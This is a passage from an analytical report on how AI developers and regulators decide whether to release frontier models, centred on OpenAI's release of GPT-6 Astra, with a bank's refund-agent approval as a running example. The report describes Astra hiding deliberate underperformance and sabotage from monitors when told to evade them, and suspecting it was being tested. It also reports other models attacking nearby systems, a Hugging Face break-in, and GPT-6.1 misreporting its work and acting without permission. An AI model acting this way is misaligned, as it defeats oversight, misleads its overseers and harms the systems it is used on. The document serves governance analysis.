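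Anthropic has to obtain outside review only in some cases, such as when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version of its report that readers can't judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish their disagreements. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so the model may already be in use when they respond.

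Mowshowitz thinks the policy's most important flaw is that it has no formal gate before release. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky sees an advantage in keeping the reports separate from release decisions, because staff can be more candid in a report that can't block a launch. Karnofsky has a point, since Anthropic's older policy gave the company a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, but candid reports can't replace someone with the power to stop a release.

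Anthropic's staff have other ways to object. At least 200 of them see the complete report. Staff can also complain anonymously that the company has broken its policy, and can send the complaint to an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, they can send it to a board member.

The EU's *Code of Practice* is stricter about the decision itself. Under Measure 4.2, developers that sign the code may proceed only if they have found the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards, assess the model again, and take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling it. They must also act if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. The code makes no exception for a model whose benefits outweigh an unacceptable risk, though developers still write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

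Under Measure 7.2, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that gives a detailed justification, including safety margins, and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must also explain how the developer made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. The office normally receives the report by the time of release, but the developer can send the full version up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim report containing the justification. The code does not require the developer to wait for the office's approval.

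### Legal duties on developers

The code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the EU AI Act. The Act is binding, as are two US state laws that apply to the largest developers.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Around a release | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them in August 2026 | Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | Report without undue delay |
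| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California | Report within 72 hours |

The US federal government has tried to override state AI laws, so developers should check that both still apply before relying on these dates.

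Neither state law sets a maximum level of risk. California lets developers write their own frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for violating those frameworks. This gives a written threshold some legal force but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments, and Mowshowitz wonders whether it did so to avoid violating these laws.

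The bank would have none of these duties for using a supplier's model to pay refunds, but it still has to follow ordinary banking, consumer and data protection law.

### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI disclosed on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

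OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It had already stopped some of Astra's training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

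OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. These flaws were already public, and in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with another that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

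OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

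Outside tests by Irregular were less clear. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI's experts described attacks on only two, the company could have argued that Astra did not meet it. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which committed it to stronger safeguards.

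### Astra's safeguards and their weaknesses

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks, and against Astra attacking something on its own initiative.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests designed to get around its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack nearby systems instead of solving its assigned task | 56% | 0% |
| Completed requests to write proof-of-concept attacks, standard access | 5% | 2.4% |
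| Completed the same requests, with special access for defenders | 90% | 92% |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, points out that Astra still complied with 8.5% of the requests in the first row. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI ran this test on the model alone, but its products also have filters that check requests and answers. Four outside companies tested the model and filters together and found no way around them that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ways to get help with attacks, and the company added protections against them.

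The last two rows of the table show how much depends on who gets access. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra's advanced cyber abilities. According to Forlini, the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. It planned to widen access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that in November the company also launched a version of Astra for finding software flaws.

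OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of misconduct. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. The monitoring of customers' agents runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and it can't pause tasks automatically on every route into the model.

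Astra's ability to hide underperformance also weakens OpenAI's evidence about other risks. In biology, the model scored below the company's provisional Critical levels, including 0.40 against a level of 0.60 on a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. These scores may well be accurate, because OpenAI has reported undetected underperformance only when it instructed the model to underperform. But they are less reassuring than the same scores would be from a model that can't hide underperformance.

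Independent commentators mostly accepted that Astra had reached the Critical level but questioned the evidence about its behaviour. *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a LessWrong post, disputes OpenAI's claims about what Astra can't do, including that it can't conceal messages in its reasoning. It also argues that some of the improved behaviour may be a warning sign. This is plausible, because in simulated coding work inside OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for Sol. Patience's analyst note, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026), likewise describes the loss of monitorability as real.

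Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of these limitations, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

### How much the written threshold decided

| Step | What OpenAI's framework required | What OpenAI decided for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing work | A halt to further development until it had specified adequate safeguards | To pause only the work that fell short of its new security rules |
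| Calling Astra Critical | A comparison with the written definition | How many successful attacks on hardened systems were enough |
| Restricting access | Safeguards against severe harm | Who would get the advanced abilities, and when |
| Releasing the model | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | What counted as sufficient |

Because of the threshold, OpenAI treated its own use of Astra as a danger weeks before any customer had the model, and outsiders had a definition they could check the company's conclusion against. The threshold was not the only reason for the delay, since OpenAI had paused some of the training because of the Hugging Face break-in.

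The threshold contributed least to the final step, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They relied on an internal report that the company has published only in summary. Because OpenAI has no published upper limit on risk, outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the decision. Forlini reports that the company regards sales of AI for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue.

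Later that month, OpenAI was stricter and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI has not published that bar as a number, so it held Astra back largely on its own judgement, having already released a model that had crossed its most serious written threshold.

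Beaumont describes this decision as a delay, while BBC's *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI will not release the model at all. A clear public record would have shown which account is correct. US senator Chris Van Hollen, who had asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing the first Astra, welcomed the decision but objected that without mandatory testing standards the public is simply trusting AI companies to do the right thing. OpenAI deserves credit for its restraint over GPT-6.1, but its published thresholds don't guarantee that it would make the same choice under more commercial pressure.

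### How decisions go wrong

A firm may change its threshold after seeing the results, sometimes with good reason, because tests can turn out to be faulty. OpenAI retired two biology tests it had used for Astra's predecessors. In one, the name of a setting revealed how many correct answers to look for, and some versions of the model detected this.

OpenAI handled this change fairly well. It had begun replacing the tests before it tested Astra, and it published Astra's results on both the old and the new ones. Astra was below the Critical level on all of them, so the switch did not change the outcome. If a firm reports only the new test, outsiders can't check whether the switch mattered. OpenAI's account leaves open why the score on the old test with the revealing name fell from 7.6% for Sol to zero for Astra, which is odd for a generally stronger model.

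A fixed launch date can also determine how long testing lasts. If the bank had time for only 1,000 test requests instead of 3,000, finding no errors would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the error rate instead of 0.1%, and the agent would fail the bank's 0.25% limit. Less testing should make approval harder, because the firm has to allow for more uncertainty. In practice, a rushed team may keep its best estimate and forget to account for the added uncertainty. The bank can prevent this by requiring the team to recalculate the upper bound whenever it shortens a test.

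Assessors may also depend on the people whose work they are judging. If the bank's testers report to the head of the refund project, they could lose a promotion over a bad result. The *Code of Practice* addresses this in Measure 8.1, which a developer can meet by, among other things, giving responsibility for risk assessment to a senior executive who does not also run research or products. The bank can do the same by having its testers report to the chief risk officer. This removes the most direct pressure on the testers, though they are still not fully independent, since everyone at the bank benefits when it makes money.

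### The bank's conditional approval

The risk committee can't show that the fraud investigator is wrong about the 20% chance of fraud, so it changes the proposal. It approves the service for six months instead of a year and puts $1 million in the account instead of $2 million. This should be enough, because the bank expects honest refunds of no more than $625,000 in that time. On the investigator's estimate, the chance of fraud in six months is about 10%, and the expected loss is

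$18,000 + (10% × $1 million) + (5% × $2.1 million) = $223,000.

Prorated to six months, the bank's limit is $250,000, so the service passes even if the investigator is right. The committee records the investigator's objection verbatim and the change it led to.

The approval lists the events that would reopen the decision.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Staff find four or more wrong payments in a weekly sample of 1,000 decisions | Staff approve every refund until they find the cause |
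| The agent pays out over $50,000 in a week, about twice the most the bank expects | The payment software freezes the account |
| The supplier changes the model, its settings or its safeguards | Staff approve every refund until the agent passes its tests again |
| The project team wants to add a tool, a source of data or a higher limit | The committee makes a new decision before the change |
| Another firm reports a serious incident or near miss with a similar model | The fraud team reviews the case within two working days |

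The first trigger balances early detection against false alarms. If the agent's true error rate is 0.1%, the sample will contain one wrong payment a week on average, and four or more in about one week out of 50, so the bank should expect roughly one false alarm a year. If the rate rises to 0.5%, the bank has a 73% chance of noticing in the first week and a 93% chance within two. A trigger of two wrong payments would catch the problem sooner, but it would also stop the service in about a quarter of weeks when the error rate was still 0.1%, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

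Several of these triggers resemble those in the code's Measure 7.6, which requires developers to update their report to the AI Office if, for example, a model gains new tools, its use changes materially, or a similar model is involved in a serious incident. If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. Developers must also normally update the report on their most capable models every six months.

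The bank's approval also lapses after six months. If the committee does nothing, staff go back to handling refunds, so the project team has to bring new evidence to keep the agent running.
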